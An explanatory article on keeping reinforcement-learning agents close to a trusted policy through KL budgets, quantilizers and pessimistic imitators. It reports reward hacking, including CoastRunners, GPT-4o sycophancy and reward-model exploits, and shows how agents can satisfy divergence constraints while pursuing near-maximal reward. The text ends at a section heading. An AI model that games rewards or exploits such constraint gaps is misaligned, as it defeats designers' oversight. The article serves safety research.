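# "Don't do anything I mightn't do": keeping a reward-maximising agent within what its designers might endorse

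## Imperfect rewards and the idea of staying close to a trusted policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, observes what happens and receives a number as its reward. Training adjusts its behaviour so that it earns high rewards more often. Chatbots such as ChatGPT go through a stage of reinforcement learning late in their training.

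The *reward* is the signal that training pushes the agent to maximise. It usually stands in for the designers' *utility*, which is harder to write down. Utility represents what the designers actually want, as a function of how events unfold. The two tend to agree over the range of behaviour the designers had in mind, but they can diverge once an agent becomes good enough at earning reward to leave that range. A common safeguard is to keep the agent's behaviour close to that of someone the designers trust. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed that this safeguard weakens when a learned prediction of the trusted person's behaviour replaces the person, and they proposed a stricter version.

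### When a high score is a bad sign

The boat-racing game CoastRunners provides a simple example of reward differing from utility. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the company trained an agent on the game's score. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect success in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its turns to meet them as they reappeared. Its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track.

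The same thing happened in a commercial product in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added, among other changes, a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour. Its automated evaluations had generally looked good, as had a small user trial. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company launched the update anyway. It began withdrawing it three days later.

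It is less clear how common such behaviour is in the newest systems. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that leading models earned high visible reward while doing poorly on hidden safety objectives, and that further reinforcement learning did not correct this. More recently, Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covered a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat during complex tasks. But the case for a safeguard rests only partly on how often today's models misbehave, and also on an argument about what happens when an agent pushes an imperfect reward very close to its maximum.

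Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, put that argument in mathematical form. In their model, the designer cares about several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the reward includes only some of them. They proved that maximising the reward eventually drives the designer's utility below any given level if two conditions hold. Pushing the world too far in any direction must be impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

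Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four values, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best possible arrangement gives each attribute a value of 5, for a utility of 20. If the system is rewarded only for revenue and engagement, it maximises reward by raising each of those to about 7.07 and leaving the other two at zero. Compared with the best arrangement, this raises reward from 10 to 14.1 but lowers utility from 20 to 14.1. The loss need not show early. In the simulation they plotted, utility at first rose along with the reward, then levelled off and fell.

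This is why near-maximal reward can itself be a warning sign. A moderately high score may mean that the agent is doing what the designers hoped, but an extreme one suggests that it has sacrificed whatever the reward left out. The theorem does not apply to a reward that covers everything the designer cares about, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the problem disappears if the agent can leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. They concede that this is hard to arrange when the list of such attributes is long and unknown. Cohen and colleagues also worry that a very capable agent acting in the real world would need to control anything that might threaten it, including people, to ensure near-maximal reward over the long term. They argue that, in many settings, a safety measure should at least prevent an agent from getting near-maximal reward.

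### A policy to stay close to

An agent's *history* is everything it has done and observed so far, and a *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. People have policies in this sense too, though nobody could write one down. A *trusted policy* is one, usually a human's, that the designers rely on to avoid the bad outcomes that worry them. The trust can be narrow. For example, a clerk who is bad at arithmetic can still provide a trusted policy if the designers are worried about embezzlement. The person who holds the trusted policy is called a *demonstrator* when supplying examples, and a *mentor* when available to choose an action on request.

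Nobody can compute a human's policy directly, so designers train an *imitator*, a model that predicts which action the trusted policy would take. The *base policy* is the policy that the agent must stay close to during optimisation. Ideally it would be the trusted policy itself, but in practice it is an imitator.

Language models are the most familiar case. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and each token counts as an action. OpenAI outlines its own procedure as follows. It starts from a model pre-trained to predict text, fine-tunes that model on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models", and then runs reinforcement learning with reward signals from several sources. The stages before reinforcement learning are imitation. (Some of the examples come from other models, so the demonstrator is not always a person.)

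To tie the reinforcement learning stage to the imitation that came before it, developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big) \right]$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is the response, *r* is the reward, π is the policy in training and π_ref is the base policy. The KL term measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The textbook includes the penalty because a policy that maximises a learned reward alone may exploit the errors in it. The base policy is often the model right after supervised fine-tuning, which is also how *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) defines it. β can be small. *Training Language Models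 for Introspective Oversight* (2026) set it to 0.01, so each unit of divergence subtracted 0.01 from the reward.

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models of the time had such a penalty. It remains common, but developers sometimes leave it out. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which concerns robot navigation, set the penalty's coefficient to zero and limited changes to the policy in other ways. The robots did better without the penalty, probably because the policy could adapt to arrangements of obstacles that were rare in its earlier training data. That explanation should concern a cautious designer, because designers have the least evidence about what an agent will do in rare situations.

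### Divergence, belief and simplicity

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the expected log ratio of one policy's probabilities to another's. For a single choice between actions *a*, the divergence of a proposed policy π from a base policy β (a policy here, no longer the price in the formula above) is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

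Suppose a base policy picks the first of two actions with probability 0.99 and the second with probability 0.01. An agent that picks each half the time has a divergence of 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01), or about 1.61 *nats*, the unit used with natural logarithms. An agent that always picks the second action has a divergence of ln(100), or about 4.61 nats. If the base policy gives the second action zero probability, an agent that ever picks it has an infinite divergence. This last property makes the measure attractive for safety, because an agent with a finite divergence allowance can't do anything that is impossible under the base policy.

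Cohen and colleagues suggest reading the KL divergence as a measure of evidence. Suppose an observer sees the actions but doesn't know whether the agent or the base policy chose them. If the agent did, the divergence is how much evidence of this the observer should expect to collect. Evidence of 4.61 nats shifts the odds by a factor of 100. Evidence accumulates over a sequence of actions, so a designer can cap the total over an episode or a lifetime (a *KL budget*) instead of penalising each nat. Because the agent's choices depend on what it observes, Cohen and colleagues' definition takes the worst case over all possible observations.

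The base policy has to be learned from limited examples. A *Bayesian imitator* starts with many candidate models of the demonstrator and gives each a prior weight based on how credible it is before any data arrive. Each time the demonstrator acts, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model had assigned to the action, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The new weights are the posterior. The imitator predicts the next action by averaging all the models' predictions, weighted by the posterior.

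One principled way to set the prior weights is to favour simple models, measuring simplicity by *description length*, the length of the shortest program that produces the object in question. This is also called Kolmogorov complexity, written K. A string of a million zeros has a very short description, because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Cohen and colleagues adopt a scheme that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, in which the candidates are all the models that a computer program could express, and every extra bit of program length halves a model's prior weight. No real system can carry this out exactly, but it serves as an idealisation of very careful and open-minded prediction.

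### The two rules

Suppose the owner of a small firm has an agent pay the firm's invoices and rewards it for each one cleared. The owner's utility, however, depends on the firm paying its real debts and losing nothing to fraud. An imitator has watched the owner pay four invoices, all from familiar suppliers. Now an invoice arrives from an unknown company that wants payment in advance. The owner would never pay it, but the imitator can't tell that from the four examples.

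Suppose the imitator has only three candidate models. In the simplest, the owner pays everything. The second adds an exception for strangers who want money in advance, and the third replaces the rule with a coin toss. Each of these two programs is, say, one bit longer than the first.

| Model of the owner | Prior weight | Weight after four payments | Probability of paying the new invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
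| Pays every invoice | 0.50 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Pays every invoice except advance requests from strangers | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin over each invoice | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

The coin-tossing model loses most of its weight because it gave the four payments a joint probability of only 1/16. The other two models predicted every payment perfectly, so the simpler one still has twice the weight of the other. Averaging over all three, the Bayesian imitator assigns a probability of 0.66 to the owner paying the new invoice. An agent that pays with certainty diverges from the imitator by ln(1/0.66), about 0.41 nats. This is within a budget of even one nat, so an agent rewarded for every invoice cleared will pay.

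As Cohen and colleagues put it, regularising to a Bayesian imitator amounts to the rule "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do". The agent could not have known that its action was something the person being imitated would never do, so the rule permitted it.

Their stricter rule is "Don't do anything I might never do". It uses a *pessimistic imitator*, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently credible model gives it. The second model in the table has a third of the weight and gives payment a probability of zero, so the pessimistic imitator does too. The agent's divergence from the imitator would now be infinite if it paid, so it leaves the choice to the owner. The owner refuses, and the second model's weight rises to about 0.97. One drawback of the stricter rule is that the agent would also have asked an owner who pays everything, when it had no need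 to.

The two rules differ only because the owner's policy has to be learned from examples, and they would coincide if the agent had exact access to it. Both rules are shorthand, since a KL limit penalises unlikely actions and rules out only those with a probability of zero. In "Don't do anything I mightn't do", the paper's slogan for the stricter rule, "mightn't" refers to actions that the person, for all the agent can tell, would *never* take. If it covered everything a person might not do on a given day, the rule would forbid nearly everything.

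"Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" is the name of a corollary in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020). The paper describes an agent that plans for the worst case among plausible models of its environment and can defer to a mentor. As the agent's pessimism approaches its maximum, the probability that it never takes an action the mentor would never take approaches 1, provided that such actions are not too hard to compute. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) first appeared in 2024 and was published in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025. Its abstract uses the same slogan for KL regularisation to a trusted policy, a much more widespread method, and "Don't do anything I mightn't do" for a way to repair it.

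## Choosing how to measure distance from the trusted policy

Even if the designers knew the exact probability of every action under the trusted policy, so that the agent had nothing to learn from examples, they would still have to choose how to measure the agent's distance from that policy and how much distance to allow. Measures that give similar results for ordinary behaviour can differ by a factor of more than a million in how often they allow a rare disaster.

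### What a KL penalty does to the trusted policy

Write τ for the trusted policy and treat a whole episode as one choice *x*, with probability τ(*x*). The agent maximises its expected reward minus β times KL(π‖τ), where β is again the price of divergence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the exact solution:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\tau(x)\,e^{\,r(x)/\beta}$$

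The constant *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. The objective equals β ln *Z* − β KL(π‖π\*), which shows why π\* is the best policy. The agent can't change the first term, and the second is largest when π equals π\*. The best policy is therefore the trusted policy with each outcome reweighted by the exponential of its reward. A hard cap on KL gives the same formula, with β set so that the KL equals the cap.

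Suppose the trusted policy takes some action 1% of the time, and that this action earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0. The agent takes it 2.7% of the time at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.2, and 99.6% at β = 0.1. With no penalty, the agent would always take it. Korbak and colleagues point out that a language model would then produce only its highest-scoring text, which is undesirable even if the reward is perfect.

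*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that if two outputs are equally likely under the base policy, the formula separates them only by their rewards. A KL penalty therefore can't steer the agent away from a bad output that the trusted policy is as likely to produce as a good one.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models a capable agent with an imperfect reward and finds that unrestrained maximisation ends in catastrophe unless the designers put an astronomical amount of information into the reward. But an agent kept near a baseline distribution by a soft constraint can do better than the baseline.

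KL divergence is not symmetric, so the designers must also choose its direction. The direction used so far, KL(π‖τ), averages over what the agent does, so it is infinite if the agent might take an action the trusted policy never takes. KL(τ‖π) averages over what the trusted policy does, so actions that only the agent takes never enter the sum. Suppose an agent copies an honest clerk half the time and embezzles the other half. Each honest action is half as likely under the agent as under the clerk, so KL(τ‖π) is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. KL(π‖τ) is infinite because the clerk never embezzles.

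Infinite penalties can cause problems in training, and the zero probabilities that produce them are useful only for actions the trusted person really would never take. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied simulated robots whose actions follow bell curves. The penalty includes the squared gap between the two policies' average actions, divided by twice the reference policy's variance, so a gap of 1 adds 50 nats if the reference policy's standard deviation is 0.1 and 5,000 nats if it is 0.01. Reference policies fitted to expert demonstrations had too little variance in situations the experts had never visited, which made learning slow and unstable.

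### How likely a rare disaster can become

Few disasters have a trusted probability of exactly zero. A careful bookkeeper might, through some freak slip, wire the firm's savings to a stranger in one episode out of a billion. Let *p* be the probability of the disaster under the trusted policy, *s* its probability under the agent, and *b* the KL budget for the episode. Grouping outcomes together never increases KL divergence, so the budget must at least cover the simple split between disaster and no disaster:

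$$b \;\ge\; s\ln\frac{s}{p} + (1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-p}$$

The terms that involve only *s* add up to no less than −ln 2, and the term −(1−*s*) ln(1−*p*) is never negative. Dropping the latter and rearranging gives a ceiling:

$$s \;\le\; \frac{b+\ln 2}{\ln(1/p)}$$

For *p* equal to one in a billion, ln(1/*p*) is about 20.7. A budget of 10 nats therefore allows the disaster in up to 52% of episodes, and a budget of 1 nat allows up to 8%. These ceilings are close to what an agent could achieve, since solving the first inequality exactly gives 52% and 6%.

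The limit is this lax because KL divergence restricts only the *average* log ratio. The log ratio is about 20 nats in the episodes where the agent causes the disaster and almost zero in the others, and the average comes to 10. If 10 nats were instead the maximum in any episode, the probability of a one-in-a-billion event could rise by a factor of no more than about 22,000, to about one in 45,000. Making the disaster rarer under the trusted policy doesn't help much. If its probability there is one in a trillion, a limit of 10 nats still lets the agent cause it with probability 39%. The ceiling falls to zero only when *p* is zero.

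### Why total variation is worse

Total variation distance measures how much probability the agent moves from some outcomes to others. Cohen and colleagues proved that it makes a very poor safety constraint. If an agent maximises reward under a cap on total variation, the only actions it takes more often than the trusted policy does are reward-optimal ones.

The proof is a short exchange argument. Suppose the agent had raised the probability of a suboptimal action. Moving a little of that extra probability to an optimal action would increase the expected reward without increasing the distance from the trusted policy, so the original policy can't have been the best one available.

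The theorem holds even with perfect knowledge of the trusted policy. If a total variation cap lets the agent move 10% of the probability, the agent will pursue maximal reward in about 10% of episodes, including by means the trusted policy would never use. If the designers fear near-maximal reward, the cap only determines how often they get it. KL divergence at least grows by more each time the agent multiplies an unlikely action's probability, and it rules out actions that have zero probability under the trusted policy.

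### Quantilizers

Another approach is to limit the *largest* probability ratio. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes Jessica Taylor's design for doing this, the *quantilizer*. It ranks the trusted policy's possible actions by expected reward and keeps the best ones until they account for a fraction *q* of the trusted policy's probability. It then picks one of those at random, in proportion to how likely the trusted policy was to take it. Each action it keeps becomes 1/*q* times as likely and the rest are ruled out, so no event can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as under the trusted policy. With *q* = 0.01, the probability of the one-in-a-billion disaster rises to at most one in ten million.

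The same multiplier applies to any cost that the reward leaves out. If such costs average *c* under the trusted policy, they average at most *c*/*q* under the quantilizer. Taylor showed that no other strategy with this guarantee earns more reward. *When to Use Quantilization* gives a reason to expect *c* to be small: people may forget to penalise some failures, but they are unlikely to forget the mistakes they often make themselves.

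The table compares four kinds of limit, each just loose enough to permit a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01. Chi-squared divergence, in the third row, is the average of the squared probability ratio (π/τ)² under the trusted policy, minus 1.

| What the designers limit | Limit | Ceiling for a one-in-a-billion event | Ceiling for an impossible event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation (probability moved) | 99% | 99% | 99% |
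| KL divergence | 4.61 nats | 26% | 0 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 99 | 0.03% | 0 |
| Largest probability ratio | 100 | 0.00001% | 0 |

The last three measures belong to the Rényi divergence family. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this divergence, which has an adjustable order. At order 1 it is KL divergence, at order 2 it is the logarithm of 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, and at infinite order it is the logarithm of the largest ratio. It never decreases as the order rises. All three limits in the table equal 4.61 nats on this scale, but the higher orders put more weight on the most extreme ratios.

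Best-of-*N* sampling, which developers already use, is close to a quantilizer. It draws *N* outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. An event with probability *p* in one draw appears among *N* draws with probability at most *Np*, so selection can't make it more than *N* times as likely. However, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that in robot control, selection increasingly favours candidates with overly optimistic scores as *N* grows. A cap on ratios guards against rare disasters but does little about common mistakes. If the trusted policy makes some error 1% of the time and the reward favours that error, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could make it every time.

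In a small experiment, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) placed agents on a grid with one, two or four good tiles worth 0.9 each and a corrupt tile that displayed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. An agent using Q-learning, a standard algorithm, spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. Quantilizing agents collected similar displayed reward but much higher true reward, with much more variation between runs. The best setting for quantilizing depended on the number of good tiles, which a designer may not know in advance.

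*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises that worry more generally. Lowering *q* seems to improve performance while the risk grows, possibly until a sudden failure, and the theory doesn't specify what risk designers should accept or where they can find a trusted distribution. *MONA* (2025) makes the related criticism that regularisation measures distance in a way that has nothing to do with risk. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says limits on the amount of optimisation are unlikely to be worth their drawbacks, because they restrict all of an agent's planning.

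Over a long task, the increases in probability multiply. An agent that quantilizes ten successive choices at *q* = 0.01 can make a particular sequence 100¹⁰ times likelier than under the trusted policy, so the guarantee has to cover whole plans. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

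The examples so far assume that a disaster earns a moderate reward. If the reward can be enormous, the agent need not cause the disaster often. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that the outcome then depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rare under the base policy. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a value *t* falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of *t*.

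Suppose the reward has a heavy tail under the trusted policy, exceeding *t* with probability 1/*t*³. The agent arranges to score above a million in one episode out of 100,000, which adds at least 10 to its average reward. The trusted policy scores that high with probability 10⁻¹⁸, so the agent's KL divergence from it is about 10⁻⁵ × ln(10⁻⁵/10⁻¹⁸), or 0.0003 nats. The agent could get the same gain with even less divergence by aiming for higher scores less often. With the light tail *e*⁻ᵗ, the original plan would produce a divergence of about 10 nats.

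Kwa and colleagues proved the general result that, for any heavy-tailed reward, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence from the base policy arbitrarily close to zero. If utility is light-tailed, these policies achieve almost no more of it than the base policy does, because they almost always behave in the same way. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the theorem describes wasted optimisation and doesn't require a disaster. More hopefully, they also proved that relaxing the KL penalty raises utility without limit if utility has no upper limit, and utility and the error in the reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other.

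Independence is a strong condition. The paper gives an example in which the error averages zero at every level of utility, but is large for mediocre outputs and absent for very good or very bad ones. The highest scores then come from mediocre outputs with large positive errors, so selecting for high scores gains no utility.

Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, which score text by predicting human preferences, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that the larger model scored too highly. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have increased the KL divergence from the base model by about 13 nats and raised the average score by only about 0.02. The KL penalty would have stopped this particular exploit, because the sequence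 was so improbable under the base model.

That evidence comes from two small models and a limited search. Kwa and colleagues also note that earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton found utility falling as optimisation continued, which the hopeful theorem would rule out. They suspect that errors in real reward models depend on utility, and conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain how well training on imperfect rewards has worked.

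One remedy is to bound the reward. This can backfire if the utility is itself heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with clipped profits has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. Another remedy is to use a stricter divergence. In the example above, the plan with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million. Zhang and colleagues proved that Rényi limits keep the average reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails, though not for power laws like 1/*t*³. In their experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties also kept the reward closer than KL did to a better measure of quality. For power laws, a chi-squared limit still works if the reward has a finite variance, because the average reward can then rise by at most its standard deviation times the square root of the divergence.

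### Chi-squared divergence and what to measure it on

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) turned this kind of inequality into a guarantee about utility. They assume that reward and utility have a positive correlation *r* in the situations the base policy visits. For example, when people drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But when they rewarded an agent for average speed, it learned to block motorway on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast and left cars stuck on the ramps.

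Let *g* be the agent's gain in average reward over the base policy, in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that its gain in utility, also in standard deviations, is at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the base policy. The gain *g* can never exceed the square root of χ². At a correlation of 0.5 it must reach 87% of that maximum before the bound guarantees any improvement, and at 0.9 it must reach 44%. The designers also have to estimate *r*, which is hard when they can't write the utility down.

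The guarantee applies to divergence between *occupancy measures*, which describe how often each policy reaches each state and takes each action there. Penalties usually compare the policies' action probabilities at each step instead. In a simulation of insulin dosing, an agent gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but they differ in longer interactions.

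The next table gives some of the results as median "true" reward. True reward stands in for utility, so higher is better. For the chatbot, it came from a larger reward model than the one used in training.

| Method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599.0 | 9.2 | 2.4 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
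| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as on actions | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as on actions | 9.17 |

The case for measuring occupancy is stronger than the case for chi-squared. In the glucose simulation, switching from actions to occupancy made a large difference with either divergence, while switching from KL to chi-squared made little. For the chatbot, chi-squared's advantage of 0.13 is smaller than the spread between training runs with KL. These figures also come from choosing the penalty strength with the highest true reward for each method, which a real designer couldn't do. Laidlaw and colleagues found, though, that chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths.

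Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) refined the method in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* by training agents against the worst utility function consistent with a given correlation. The resulting chi-squared penalty is slightly different, and it gave better worst-case results than the original in all five of their environments. Some algebra shows that the two papers' bounds turn positive under exactly the same condition, so the new penalty changes which policy scores best but not which policies the theory guarantees are improvements.

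*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested whether any penalty strength would make an agent prefer a good policy to both a safe starting policy and a cheating one. With a chi-squared penalty on occupancy in the game Rocks and Diamonds, no strength worked in any of ten runs. In a tomato-watering game, some strength worked in either none or three of the ten runs, depending on how the agents chose actions. A penalty can't help if the good policy is further from the safe one than the cheating policy is and also earns less reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that near-optimal results require either a good enough reference policy or a good enough reward.

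### A price per token or a total budget

Language-model developers usually penalise divergence at a fixed rate per token. This doesn't limit the total divergence, because an agent that finds a strategy with a high enough reward will diverge despite the penalty. Cohen and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried a fixed rate. Once their agent discovered a high-reward strategy, the penalty became too small to matter, and when they raised the rate enough to prevent that, the agent never learned anything useful.

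They switched to a hard budget for each episode and designed a network that stays within it. Before each token, the network sets what fraction of the remaining budget to use. It then blends its proposed probabilities with the base policy's until the divergence matches that amount. After picking a token, it deducts the log ratio of the two policies' probabilities for that token from the budget.

Per-token averages can make a large divergence look small. At 0.04 nats per token, the total over a 256-token conversation is about 10 nats, enough to raise the probability of the one-in-a-billion disaster to roughly one half. Over 1,000 tokens the total is 40 nats, more than enough to make the disaster certain.

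The period that a budget covers matters just as much. An agent allowed 1 nat per episode could cause the disaster about 60 times in 1,000 episodes. If the 1 nat has to cover all 1,000 episodes together, the chance of even one disaster is at most about 12%. But the agent could still copy the trusted policy almost everywhere and use its whole lifetime budget at a single moment.

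## Why a learned copy of the trusted policy protects too little

A KL budget reliably stops an agent from doing what the trusted policy τ would never do only if it measures the agent's divergence from τ itself. Cohen and colleagues proved that this protection can fail when the budget uses an imitator of τ instead, even if the imitator is an ideal Bayesian learner with an enormous amount of data.

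### Two small divergences and an infinite one

The agent and the trusted policy can both be arbitrarily close to the base policy in KL divergence while the agent's divergence from the trusted policy is infinite (Proposition 1 in the paper). This cannot happen with ordinary distance, where two villages within a mile of the same church are at most two miles apart.

The proof uses a single yes-or-no choice. Suppose a clerk (τ) never embezzles, an imitator of the clerk (ξ) gives embezzlement a probability of 1%, and the agent (π) copies the imitator exactly. KL(π‖ξ) is zero because the two policies are identical, and KL(τ‖ξ) is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. But KL(π‖τ) is infinite, because the agent might embezzle and the clerk never does. In the paper's general version, τ is a Bernoulli distribution (a weighted coin toss) with probability 0, and the other two policies have probability ε/2,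 where ε can be any limit up to 1 on the first two divergences.

Training an imitator controls only KL(τ‖ξ). The imitator's score is the log probability it gave to each action the demonstrator took, and KL(τ‖ξ) is how far its average score falls below the best possible average. Giving probability to an action the demonstrator never takes lowers the score only because it leaves less probability for the actions the demonstrator does take. Giving 1% to embezzlement therefore lowers the average score by just 0.01 nats per decision. A reward-maximising agent can then raise that 1% to a certainty with a KL divergence from the imitator of 4.6 nats.

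Bayesian imitators come with a strong guarantee about KL(τ‖ξ). Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof of it, which rests on one inequality. For any candidate model ν with prior weight *w*(ν), and any sequence of actions *a*,

$$\xi(a) \;\ge\; w(\nu)\,\nu(a)$$

The inequality holds because ξ is a weighted average that includes ν. If the true demonstrator is one of the candidates, with prior weight *w*, the imitator's total shortfall is at most ln(1/*w*) nats, however long it runs. For a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, that limit is about 69 nats. But the inequality also holds for candidates that misdescribe the demonstrator, and the main theorem applies it to candidates that predict something terrible.

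### An imitator that considers every program

The theorem concerns an imitator that uses *Solomonoff induction*, in which every computer program is a candidate model. Each program receives the history so far and an endless supply of random coin flips, and outputs the next action. The model's probability for an action is the chance, over all possible coin flips, that the program outputs it. Some programs run forever without outputting an action, so a model's probabilities may sum to less than 1, which makes it a *semi-distribution*. A program ℓ bits long gets a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ). These weights add up to at most 1 because no program in the language used is the beginning of another.

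A computer can approach the ideal predictions by running more programs for longer, but it can't determine how close it has come, because no algorithm can determine in general which programs will eventually produce an output.

### Near-maximal reward at a fixed price

An *event* is any condition on the history that a program can check, such as "an invoice in yen has just arrived". Suppose an event *E* happens for the first time after a history *h*. Let *R* be the agent's total reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 (the paper writes *U*). Let *V*\* be the highest expected value of *R* that any policy could achieve from this point, where the agent also uses Solomonoff induction to predict what it will observe. Theorem 1 states that for every target *v* below *V*\*, there is a policy π with an expected reward above *v* and

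$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi) \;<\; \big[\,K(E) + K(R) + K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big) + d\,\big]\ln 2$$

The divergence covers the rest of the agent's lifetime. *K* is description length in bits, and ln 2 converts bits to nats. The constant *d* is the length of some general-purpose code for planning, and ξ(*h*) is the probability the scheme assigned to the history. No term depends on how the demonstrator would react to *E*, so the bound is the same for an honest demonstrator and a dishonest one with the same history.

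The 2024 version of the paper divides by log 2 where this formula multiplies by ln 2. The proof supports multiplication, so the printed bound is still true but about twice as large as it needs to be.

### Every model has a twin

The proof builds a twin for every candidate program. The twin checks whether *E* has happened and runs the original program if it hasn't. Once *E* has happened, the twin instead runs a planner that searches for a policy with an expected reward above *v*. At the firm that pays invoices, one candidate model might describe the owner's habits perfectly. Its twin predicts the same behaviour until the first invoice in yen arrives, and then predicts that the owner will do whatever clears the most invoices.

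Let Δ be the number of bits this adds to a program, which is at most the sum in square brackets above. Each twin therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight. Until *E* happens, the twin and the original assign every action the same probability, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. The weights of all the models sum to 1, so the twins together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total when *E* happens. From then on, every twin predicts the planner's actions. The imitator therefore assigns any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the planner's probability, so the log ratio of the planner's probability to the imitator's is at most Δ ln 2.

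Suppose the twins are 20 bits longer than the originals. Their share is about one in a million, so if no other models predict the planner's behaviour, an imitator acting on its own would switch to it about once in a million lifetimes. An agent that switches every time diverges by at most 20 ln 2, or 13.9 nats, over its lifetime. If that lifetime contains a million actions, the average is at most 0.000014 nats per action.

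Most of this KL divergence builds up near the start, because the imitator treats the agent's actions as further evidence about the demonstrator. Suppose the ordinary models give each of the planner's actions a probability of 1/32. The agent's first four actions after the switch then add about 3.5, 3.5, 3.4 and 2.8 nats. By that point the twins have as much weight as all the ordinary models together. The fifth action adds 0.7 nats, the sixth adds 0.03, and all later actions together add almost nothing. Cohen and colleagues saw a similar pattern, with most of the divergence coming early, when they trained a language model.

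A stricter divergence makes the switch harder to fit within the limit, but it doesn't remove the twins. The bound limits the log ratio for every sequence of actions, as well as on average, so even a cap on the largest probability ratio permits the switch if the cap is 2^Δ or higher. Under a tighter limit, the agent can still switch at random in some lifetimes. A KL limit of 4.61 nats would allow the 20-bit switch in at least a third of them. The equivalent cap of 100 on the probability ratio would allow it in about one lifetime in 10,000 if the twins held only their minimum share.

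### Waiting for something new

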